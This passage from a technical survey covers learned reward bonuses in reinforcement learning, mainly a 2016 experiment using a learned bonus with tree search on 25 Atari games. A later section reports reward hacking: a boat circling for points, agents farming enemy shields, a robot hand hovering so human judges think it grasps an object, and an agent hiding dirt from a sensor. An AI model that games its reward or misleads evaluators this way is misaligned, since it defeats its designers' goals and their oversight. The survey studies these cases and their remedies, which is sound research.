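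The learned reward had the advantage when the agent itself changed. Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down in the agent's controls. New agents still learned well from the reward, because it depends on where the agent goes and not on which action took it there. RL² did poorly, since its policy was still fitted to the old controls. The reward also helped agents with four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning, a different learning algorithm from the one it had been trained with. The foraging rewards, by contrast, suited one particular planning depth or model. A reward trained to work for many randomly initialized agents may be less closely tied to any one agent, although all these tests took place in small grids.

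### Learning more than the reward

If no episode earns any objective reward, LIRPG's meta-gradient is zero and the bonus never improves. PGRD has the same problem, because both r and b stay at zero. These methods can make rare points more useful, but the agent has to find the first ones some other way.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) introduces IRPO, an algorithm that uses fixed exploration rewards. IRPO makes several copies of a base policy and trains each copy for five updates on a different exploration reward. It then measures how much objective reward each copy earns and uses the chain rule to pass the gradient of that reward back through the five updates to the base policy. LIRPG uses almost the same calculation to improve the bonus, but IRPO keeps its bonuses fixed and improves the base policy, so that five exploration updates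 from it lead to high objective reward. Cho and Tran report better performance than existing exploration methods in grid worlds and continuous control tasks. But the method still fails if none of the exploration rewards leads a copy to score a point.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* (2026) alternates between training a policy and a reward function, and penalises the learned reward for moving far from one that engineers wrote by hand. The method aims to correct the handwritten reward's flaws while keeping its reliability. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) analyses how much experience such two-level training requires. Its outer problem evaluates a reward by the policy that is optimal for it, whereas LIRPG evaluates a bonus after a single policy update.

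The most ambitious successors learn the entire rule for updating an agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, trained such a rule on toy environments and found that it also worked on Atari games. In its much larger successor, DiscoRL, each agent outputs action probabilities along with extra predictions that have no fixed meaning (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A "meta-network" takes these outputs and the rewards as input and produces targets, and the agent adjusts its outputs towards them. A meta-gradient then changes the meta-network so that agents that learn from it earn more reward.

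This work has the same structure as the optimal reward problem, but a bonus can only add a number to the reward, while the meta-network can also change what the agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. Oh and colleagues found that some of the predictions came to indicate upcoming large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be.

Researchers trained one version of the learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on those games and two further collections. They then used both versions to train new agents in environments not used to discover the rules, including the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 matched or surpassed rules designed by people on Atari, Crafter and the Procgen games.

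Finding such a rule takes a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores. Gaspard repeated the procedure with a small amount of computation, using 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Agents using the resulting rule did better than agents using the untrained rule on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. For those six, Gaspard also trained agents with Disco103 and with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network. The table gives the average score of five agents per method after 4 million steps.

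| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q\*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games, even though all four Atari games in the table were among those used to discover Disco103. Disco103 had previously trained large networks on screen images, whereas Gaspard's agents were small, saw the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, and had far less time to learn. So the table doesn't contradict the published results, but it suggests that how well a discovered rule works, like a learned bonus, can depend on the kind of agent that uses it.

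Researchers can also search for such rules without meta-gradients. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models write and revise update rules as executable programs, which a person can read. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches to meta-learning on performance, interpretability, training time and the amount of experience required.

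## The test on 25 Atari games

A 2016 experiment by Guo and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that a learned bonus can help a limited search in a large game. They had UCT play 25 Atari games, with the score alone and with a bonus learned by PGRD. They also tested whether a larger search without a bonus would do as well in the same time.

### How the agents trained and played

The standard search drew 100 samples per decision, each 100 frames long. The agent chose an action every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so a full sample covered 25 choices.

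The researchers simplified the rewards by counting any increase in score as +1 and any decrease as −1, whatever its size. They also ended a sample when the player lost a life, even if the real game would have continued. Losing a life carried no direct penalty, but the search could not count any points that came after it.

For each game, PGRD trained a bonus network for 5,000 games or a million steps, whichever came first. The researchers tried four initial learning rates on Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert, then used the best one for every game. After training, they froze the network and had the agent play 20 evaluation games, which differed from one another because UCT's search is partly random. They left out games such as Pong and Boxing, where UCT already gets the highest possible score.

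### Scores with and without the bonus

The bonus significantly raised the average score in 18 of the 25 games. The score rose more than tenfold in four of them, between twofold and tenfold in seven, and by 20% to 81% in the other seven. The table gives some of the largest gains and three less favourable results. The last columns show two larger searches that used the score alone.

| Game | Score alone | Score plus bonus | Score alone, twice the depth | Score alone, twice the samples |
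|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Assault | 1,477 | 1,490 | 1,495 | 1,550 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 109,083 | 144,410 |

The bonus made no significant difference in Assault, Bank Heist, Beam Rider, Berzerk, Centipede or Video Pinball. The score in Up'n Down fell by 19%, or about two standard errors.

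Those standard errors measure variation across 20 evaluation games played by one finished network. Guo and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the results do not show how much the scores depend on luck in training. That matters little for StarGunner or Q\*bert, where the gains are very large, but it could matter for games such as Space Invaders, where the average score rose from 1,488 to 1,824.

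### Would more search have done as well?

The network computes a bonus for the positions that the search simulates, which raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds. To test whether more searching would be a better use of that time, the researchers doubled either the depth or the number of samples of the search without a bonus. Both larger searches took slightly longer per decision than the agent with the bonus.

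In 15 of the 18 games where the bonus helped, it also gave a higher average than either larger search. These leads are more than twice their standard error in all but Battle Zone and Phoenix. In the other three games, Asterix, Robotank and Space Invaders, the deeper search did better. At least one of the larger searches also had a higher average in each of the seven games where the bonus gave no significant gain, though often by very little. Over all 25 games, the bonus was the best use of the extra time in 15, and more search was better in 10. Without Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert, the two games the researchers used for tuning, the count is 13 to 10.

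In Asterix, the deeper search was more reliable and had the higher average score, but the agent with the bonus did far better in at least one game. The deeper search scored close to 99,728 in every game, with a standard error of 16. The agent with the bonus averaged 60,353, with a standard error of 19,902. Because scores in Asterix cannot be negative, a spread that wide requires at least one game above 180,000.

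The comparison leaves out training time. At 300 milliseconds each, a million training decisions take about 83 hours, not counting updates to the network. If the agent then makes another million decisions with the finished bonus, spreading the training time over those decisions brings the total to 600 milliseconds each, about twice as long as the larger searches take. Over ten million decisions, the total falls to 330 milliseconds each. By Bratman and colleagues' definitions, the experiment shows weak mitigation, and whether it would also show strong mitigation depends on how long the agent uses the bonus.

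### What the network rewarded

Guo and colleagues looked for situations where the bonus changed the agent's choice. In one position from Ms. Pac-Man, the player is moving up towards an enemy. The network gives a negative bonus to the actions that continue towards the enemy and a positive one to those that turn away. In a position from Q\*bert, it penalises the move that would take the character off the pyramid and rewards the others. In both positions, the immediate change in score is zero for every action.

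The researchers also plotted the bonus for each of five actions over a whole game of Q\*bert. The action with the highest bonus kept changing, so the network had learned more than a general preference for certain moves. Zheng and colleagues later found the same for agents that learn a policy instead of searching. They recorded 100,000 steps of play in each game, and the bonus for most actions varied widely between states.

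These examples make it plausible that the bonus works by warning of delayed harm, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from such warnings. A much cruder bonus, such as 0.1 points for every action in every state, might achieve some of the same effect. Ignoring discounting, a sample would collect 1 point in bonuses if the player died after 10 choices and 2.5 if the player survived all 25. The search would then favor actions that keep the player alive, even though the bonus contains no information about enemies or pyramids.

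Guo and colleagues did not test a constant bonus of this kind. It could not help the agent avoid a death beyond the planning depth, so it would probably not explain all of the gain in Q\*bert. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with learning agents, the learned bonus usually outperformed a constant one, although they had expected the constant bonus to perform well. Most Atari games are shooting games, where surviving longer gives a player more chances to score.

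### Points and scoring events

*Reward clipping*, which cuts rewards to +1 or −1, became common after DQN used it to learn many Atari games. It keeps the network's updates similar in size from game to game.

Clipping also changes the agent's goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts as +1, the same as eating a pellet (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). An agent with clipped rewards is trained to score as often as possible, regardless of how many points each event is worth. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can make learning easier and give good results when frequent scoring is a good proxy for a high score, but can lead to poor policies when it is not. According to *Return-based Scaling*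 (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

In the 2016 experiment, UCT planned with the clipped score plus the bonus, and PGRD adjusted the bonus to increase the clipped score. PGRD therefore could not train the bonus to reflect that one target was worth more points than another. The published results are in ordinary points, so the experiment measured the bonus's success by a different reward from the one used to train it.

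Clipping may have lowered the scores in Centipede, where Guo and colleagues' four agents averaged between 2,771 and 4,450 points. In earlier experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, an agent holding a single joystick input scored 16,527, and an exhaustive search looking only about a third of a second ahead scored 125,123. A lack of planning depth cannot explain the difference, because the exhaustive search was the shallower one. Clipping is a more likely cause, because shooting a mushroom earns 1 point and shooting a spider up to 900, but both count as +1 after clipping. This would also explain why doubling the depth lowered the score, since a search that finds more targets does not necessarily find more valuable ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

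Learning agents now have other ways to handle large scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues' method, Pop-Art, tracks the average and spread of the values the network must predict and uses them to rescale those values to a standard range. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back to points, stay the same. This let them remove clipping without lowering overall performance. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a second approach, which has become more common in Atari research. The agent learns values compressed by a mathematical function, so large rewards still count for more than small ones but no longer produce huge updates.

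The scale of the rewards affects UCT even though UCT has no network to destabilise. An exploration constant of 0.1 has a noticeable effect when rewards are 1 and almost none when they are 1,000. Without clipping, a planner would need another way to put the average returns and the exploration term on a comparable scale.

### Larger searches and learned leaf values

Doubling a small search is a modest test of what search can do. Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had used a much larger search to generate training data for neural networks. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per decision to a depth of 300 and did not clip the rewards. Five games appear in both papers.

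| Game | 100 samples, with bonus | 10,000 samples, no bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q\*bert | 47,599 | 18,850 |
| Breakout | 746 | 406 |
| Beam Rider | 2,794 | 7,233 |
| Seaquest | 2,023 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 1,824 | 2,354 |

In Q\*bert and Breakout, the bonus helped more than taking a hundred times as many samples. In the other three games, the larger search found points that the small search missed even with the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues' UCT agent also used more samples and searched deeper than the small search. Among the 24 games that both papers cover, the small search with the bonus scored higher than their agent in 12 and lower in 12, although their agent had to stop after five minutes of play.

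None of the larger searches learns from earlier games, whereas the bonus network had up to 5,000 games of experience. The experiment therefore shows that stored experience can be more useful than extra search, but not that a bonus is the best way to store it. Guo and colleagues mention leaf evaluation as the classical remedy for a short search, but object that the right values are often unknown in practice. A network could have learned those values from the same games, but Guo and colleagues did not test such an agent.

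The closest substitute for that missing test is *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), which uses a different kind of planner. Its search extends a sample only while the sample keeps reaching screens with a new feature, such as a pixel in a shade that pixel has not had before in the current search. Each decision uses 100 emulator steps of 15 frames each. The paper's agent, N-CPL, adds two networks, one to suggest actions during the search and one to estimate future return at the leaves. It scored higher than the same planner without learning in 49 of 53 games.

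For another comparison, *MiniZero* (2023) gives results for a version of MuZero, which also learns its leaf values, with 50 samples per decision. The next table covers five of the games in which the 2016 bonus brought no significant gain.

| Game | UCT with bonus | O'Toole and colleagues' planner without learning | N-CPL | MiniZero's version of MuZero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assault | 1,490 | 768 | 3,080 | 19,448 |
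| Bank Heist | 248 | 437 | 709 | 999 |
| Beam Rider | 2,794 | 3,522 | 3,561 | 24,394 |
| Berzerk | 460 | 620 | 4,121 | 742 |
| Centipede | 3,987 | 55,496 | 62,654 | 49,823 |

Both agents with learned leaf values scored higher than UCT with the bonus in all five games, so the bonus failed there even though higher scores were possible. In Assault and Berzerk, N-CPL's networks raised the planner's score at least fourfold. These results do not show that leaf values are better than bonuses, because both agents also learn which actions to try, which may account for much of the gain, and the searches differ in other ways. In Demon Attack, UCT with the bonus scored higher than both agents, with 121,472 against 10,876 for N-CPL and 85,108 for MiniZero's agent. A fair test would train a bonus, a leaf evaluation and an action network on the same games and use each in the same search.

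The experiment also provides little evidence about agents without a perfect model. *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (2018) notes that earlier emulator planners used the console's memory states, which human players cannot see. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the bonus network received only the screen as input, but the search could restore the exact state of the game and simulate each action's result exactly. The bonus therefore had to make up for limited depth and sampling, but not for mistaken predictions. The evidence that PGRD can correct for mistaken predictions comes from a small foraging world.

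### How the scores compare with later agents

Atari agents have improved greatly since 2016. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark in all 57 standard games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor that needs far less experience, and also lists Agent57's scores. The table compares both agents with the 2016 planner.

| Game | UCT with bonus | MEME after 1 billion frames | Agent57 after 90 billion frames |
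|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alien | 12,614 | 83,683 | 252,890 |
| Amidar | 1,122 | 14,369 | 28,671 |
| Asterix | 60,353 | 769,804 | 763,477 |
| Battle Zone | 17,450 | 776,770 | 868,540 |
| Breakout | 746 | 831 | 697 |
| Q\*bert | 47,599 | 238,454 | 437,607 |
| StarGunner | 826,785 | 264,286 | 796,115 |
| Wizard of Wor | 198,495 | 71,942 | 134,441 |

The later agents score far higher than the 2016 planner in most games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports even higher scores for MuZero in some of them, including 741,813 points in Alien and 998,425 in Asterix. The 2016 planner fell short of the average human scores that *Atari-5* (2022) lists for Amidar, Bank Heist, Battle Zone, Beam Rider, Berzerk and Centipede. But in StarGunner and Wizard of Wor it outscored both agents in the table, which shows that a small search can play well when it has a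 perfect model and a suitable bonus.

The scores do not rank the methods, because the conditions differ too much:

- **Access to the game.** MEME and Agent57 learn from play and do not search with the emulator. The 2016 planner can simulate up to 10,000 frames for every decision, so a million training decisions can use 10 billion simulated frames, ten times MEME's total in the table.
- **Length of play.** MuZero's games could last 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes. Bellemare and colleagues and O'Toole and colleagues stopped after 18,000. Guo and colleagues give no figure for the longest game they allowed, and in a game such as StarGunner a good player can keep scoring for as long as play continues.
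- **Available actions.** Some researchers let the agent choose from all 18 joystick actions and others only from those that a game uses. O'Toole and colleagues note that this reduces the choices in Breakout from 18 to 4, which makes a search with 100 samples much easier.
- **Computing power.** O'Toole and colleagues ran each trial on a single virtual processor core for just under three days. By their account, each MuZero run used 40 of Google's TPU chips.

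Even the scores of a single agent vary between papers. *Agent57* (2020) gives 991,384 points for Asterix and 790 for Breakout, while the later table gives 763,477 and 697. The 2016 planner's score of 746 in Breakout therefore falls between the two published results for Agent57.

### Attempts to repeat or extend the result

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 25-game experiment. The closest extension is Zheng and colleagues' work on learned bonuses for agents that do not search. Twelve of their 15 Atari games were also in the 2016 experiment, including Beam Rider and Up'n Down, where the bonus had not helped the planner. In both games, a learned bonus raised the learning agent's score. But Zheng and colleagues' tuning may have inflated these gains, and they changed both the kind of agent and the algorithm that trains the bonus. Their results support the broader idea that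 an agent can learn a useful bonus from the score, but do not show whether UCT's gains would recur in a second training run.

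## When the score is not what the designer wants

Guo and colleagues counted a bonus as a success when it raised the score, which makes sense as long as a higher score means better play. In some games, though, an agent can score higher by abandoning the task the designer wanted it to do.

### Circling in CoastRunners

Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points for progress along the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

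OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it averaged about 20 percent more points than human players. According to OpenAI, circling scored more than any normal run of the course could. Even a perfect maximiser of the score would therefore have no reason to race normally, so the fault lies in the score, not in the agent's limits.

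DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The comparison with the bicycle that rode in circles fits because the boat gains points for each target and never loses them. But the targets were part of the game's own scoring rule, not a hint added by OpenAI, so a score can be the wrong goal even when researchers didn't design it. The game's developers wrote the rule for people, who don't need points to know that a race has a finish.

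In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) call CoastRunners an Atari game, which is almost certainly a mistake. It is not in the list of Atari games in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the Arcade Learning Environment documentation. OpenAI ran its experiments on Universe, a platform that also offered web games. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes a first release with 1,000 browser Flash games, 100 of which had reward functions. Where a game showed its score on the screen, a neural network could read it and pass it to the agent as a reward. CoastRunners was probably one of the Flash games. Universe gave agents only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse, with no emulator state to save and restore. The CoastRunners result therefore shows how a learning agent responded to a bad score, and applying it to a planner like UCT requires a further inference.

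### A reward for damage in StarCraft

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly described by the researchers involved. Dharna and colleagues chose cases that had surprised people, so the collection is good evidence of how such failures happen but not of how common they are.

One of the new accounts comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit. To guide learning, the designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regain lost shields over time, so the agents learned to spare a Protoss unit they could have killed, wait for its shields to recover, and damage them again.

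Suppose an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shields. Killing it at once earns 100. Stripping its shields, waiting for them to recharge, and stripping them again earns 50 per round for as long as the battle lasts. The reward counts damage but not recovery, just as the bicycle's reward counted approach but not retreat. The same repair should work, which is to deduct a point for every point of shield the enemy regains. Here the researchers had written the faulty reward themselves, and they could easily check whether the agents achieved the real aim of winning the battle. After they closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

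### NetHack and its score

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that runs in a text terminal. The player has to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, escape through five extremely hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this "ascending". The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a player whose character dies has to start over. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a testbed for learning agents.

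A program can easily detect an ascension, but rewarding only ascension would teach an agent nothing, because an untrained agent never gets that far. For now, Küttler and colleagues recommend comparing agents by the game's score, which depends on depth reached, monsters killed, gold collected and other things. They consider the score a sensible measure of early progress but doubt that an agent trained to maximise it would learn to win. They note that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible.

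Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that 483 entrants registered for the 2021 challenge and submitted 631 programs. The organisers ranked programs first by the number of ascensions and then by median score. No program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the result. The winner's median score was 5,300.

Each program had to play every kind of character, from sturdy Valkyries to feeble Tourists. An entrant could raise the median score by improving the weak characters, but a Valkyrie already above the median wouldn't raise it by scoring three times as much. A weak character can survive longer by staying near the surface, where the monsters are less dangerous. In some entries, the characters hardly ever left the first level except by accident, such as by falling through a hole. Many starved, probably in part because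 an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food.

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents learned to camp on the early levels and kill monsters there. Hambro and colleagues, who ran the contest, describe staying on the top levels as intentional and say that many teams favoured the score over progress into the dungeon. The winning neural entry, which mostly stayed on the first level, combined a trained network for fighting with exploration rules written by its programmers. The score still failed as a measure, but because some of the camping was a decision by people who had read the ranking rules, it is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning discovers by itself.

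NetHack is also a less clear-cut case than CoastRunners, because much of the camping came from the agents' limits. In a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players, the average score was 6.98 million, more than a thousand times the winning program's median. Camping is therefore a good way to score only for an agent too weak to survive further down. A much stronger agent would probably have to descend to score more, though pursuing a higher score may still not lead it to the amulet.

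### A proxy and a true reward

Researchers use *proxy* for a reward that stands in for the designer's goal, and *true reward* for one that would express the goal exactly. In CoastRunners, OpenAI's benchmark judged the agent by the objective reward, which was itself a proxy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

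J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. In CoastRunners, π races and π′ circles the lagoon. The definition requires only that such a pair exist, whether or not an agent ever finds it.

By this standard, almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, the only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. Suppose the designer cares only about laps, and the proxy gives 1 point per lap and 0.01 per target. An agent that wastes some of its time can use that time to hit targets while giving up a tiny fraction of a lap, which raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Making the targets worth less only shrinks the fraction of a lap the agent can give up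 this way.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt examined whether misspecified rewards do more harm as agents improve. They built four environments with such rewards and varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once the agent passed a certain level of ability.

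A higher score can still go with progress in the game, as recent results from NetHack show. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave language models a library of ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, to use in place of single keystrokes. Because a higher score does not always bring an agent closer to winning, they also measured progress by the dungeon level and experience level an agent reached, on a scale derived from human games. Across 14 models, without further training, the skills raised the average score from 84 to 318 and average progress from 0.69% to 1.98%. They then trained two small models with the change in score as the reward, and the models with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth as those without. For agents this early in the game, a rising score is still a rough sign of progress, although they are far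 from the stage where an expert could win with a low score.

More capable systems still have this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and as a result several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively.

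### What a bonus trained on the score would do

If the objective reward is the wrong goal, the planner should behave worse as PGRD gets better at increasing that reward. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, since nobody appears to have tried it in CoastRunners.

In a simplified version of the game that lasts 100 seconds, a boat that races hits one target every 5 seconds and scores 20. The lagoon is 10 seconds away, and a boat that circles there hits three targets every 10 seconds, so it scores 27. A planner that looks only 5 seconds ahead races, as the designer wants, but only because racing earns 1 point in that time and turning toward the lagoon earns none.

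While PGRD trains a bonus, the planner picks some of its moves at random, so the boat may eventually end up in the lagoon, where points arrive faster than average. With the Atari experiment's settings of 15 decisions per second and a β of 0.99, a move keeps about 22% of the credit for a point that arrives ten seconds later. PGRD would therefore tend to raise the bonuses on the moves that lead into the lagoon. Once these bonuses are large enough, the planner leaves the course and its score rises from 20 to 27. The designer judges the bonus by the score, and so keeps it.

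PGRD might fail to find the lagoon, in which case the bonus could improve the racing. But that would be luck, and neither more training nor a larger bonus network would make that improvement more reliable. One designer might want the boat to finish the race, while another wants it to hit as many targets as possible. If both train on the score, PGRD receives the same numbers from both and learns the same bonus, which cannot suit both designers.

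*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* turns this reasoning into a theorem. It distinguishes the true reward from the reward the agent observes, with the boat race as one example, and measures a policy by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If any true reward could lie behind any observed reward, then for every true reward that fits what the agent has seen, its opposite fits equally well. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret possible. Improving on this bound requires outside information about how the two rewards are related.

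A designer could supply such information through the form of the bonus, for instance by allowing only a bonus for progress along the course and letting PGRD set its weight. The boat might then race better, but the knowledge that progress matters would come from the designer, and training on the score would lower the weight whenever progress took the boat away from the lagoon.

Changing the objective reward would be simpler. If the designer judges the boat by its finishing place and trains the bonus on that, the score can stay in the internal reward as a hint, with a weight that PGRD adjusts. The optimal reward problem allows this because the objective reward can be anything the designer can measure. This should work for a race that the agent sometimes finishes, but in NetHack it would fail at the start, because an agent that never ascends gives PGRD nothing to learn from.

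### Information from outside the score

*Inverse reward design* treats the reward that the designer wrote as evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent assumes that the designer chose the reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. Let w̃ be the written reward, M̃ those environments, and w a candidate for the true reward. Bayes' rule gives

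P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) · P(w)

The first factor on the right is large if the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃ scores well under w. In a new environment, the agent can then plan cautiously by choosing behaviour that does acceptably well under every candidate that is still likely.

Suppose the designer had in mind only courses without a lagoon, where a boat that goes for the targets also finishes. The written reward then fits a designer who cares about targets and one who cares about progress equally well. On the course with the lagoon, racing earns 20 if targets matter and, say, 20 if progress matters, while circling earns 27 if targets matter and 0 if progress matters. An agent that picks the strategy with the better worst case will race, since racing earns 20 either way and circling could earn 0.

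The method assumes that the written reward worked in some environment. That assumption is doubtful for CoastRunners, because OpenAI's agent trained on the course that had the lagoon. The game's developers saw their score work, but with human players, who were not trying only to maximise it. To draw the right conclusion, the agent would need a model of how people play.

OpenAI's proposals also rely on people. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or learn from human judgments of its play. In a method from 2017, a person repeatedly watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The algorithm fits a reward function that gives the preferred clips more reward, then uses it to train the agent. (Motif, a method for NetHack, takes such comparisons from a language model.) OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of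 feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but did not report testing this.

Such judgments supply the missing information because a person can see that the boat isn't racing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* points to another advantage. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward in the lagoon is too high, nothing the agent observes elsewhere reveals the error. A demonstration or a careful human evaluation can provide evidence about the lagoon's reward from outside the lagoon.

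Human judges can also be wrong about what an agent has done. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while human judges watched through a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The experimenters solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

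A designer who knows how an agent might exploit a proxy can also forbid or penalise those actions. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests this on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty, and the true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin. The agent incurs a penalty, or "cost", of one unit each time it covers dirt and one unit if it ends the episode still carrying dirt.

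| | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations of honest cleaning | 0 | 20 |
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| Final true reward, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times the agent covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor cannot distinguish the two agents, but only the second delivers anything. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second agent also trained for longer and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations. Osei used a single layout and compared one final run of each agent.

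Osei also proves that in every episode

total gain in proxy reward = total true reward + total cost

since each patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's hands. For the agent with the penalty, the figures are 3 = 2 + 1, so it delivered two units and was still carrying a third when time ran out. For the other agent Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2, which does not quite fit the table: the sensor starts at 20, so a final reading of 23 implies a gain of 3.

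Osei's agent never receives the true reward directly, but the penalty conveys it indirectly. The agent trains on the gain in proxy reward minus twice the cost, which by the identity equals the true reward minus the cost, ignoring discounting and shaping. Osei could write such a penalty because the grid allows only two ways to fool the sensor, and both were known. A designer who penalised camping in NetHack would have no comparable proof that the list of exploits was complete.

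## Bonuses for novelty

PGRD and LIRPG learn their bonuses from the score, so they have nothing to learn from until the agent scores. When points are very rare, a designer can instead write a bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, much as the recency bonus kept the foraging birds moving. Such a bonus usually has a fixed formula and a weight that the designer picks after a few trials. The designer assumes that an agent that sees more of the game will find more points.

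### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

The oldest method is to count. MBIE-EB, an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008, adds the bonus

β / √N(s,a)

where N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action *a* in state *s*, and β is a weight. With β = 0.05, the bonus is 0.05 after one visit, 0.005 after a hundred and 0.0005 after ten thousand. The bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error in an average, so it stays large where the agent's estimates are still unreliable. In small worlds, this bonus comes with a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best behaviour. A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N explores too little for such a guarantee.

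UCT's exploration term has a similar form, but it counts visits only within the current search, whereas N(s,a) covers the agent's whole life.

Plain counting fails in Atari games because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the count with a *pseudo-count*. They train a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ its probability just after. If the model simply counted, a screen that had appeared N times out of n would have ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

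N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

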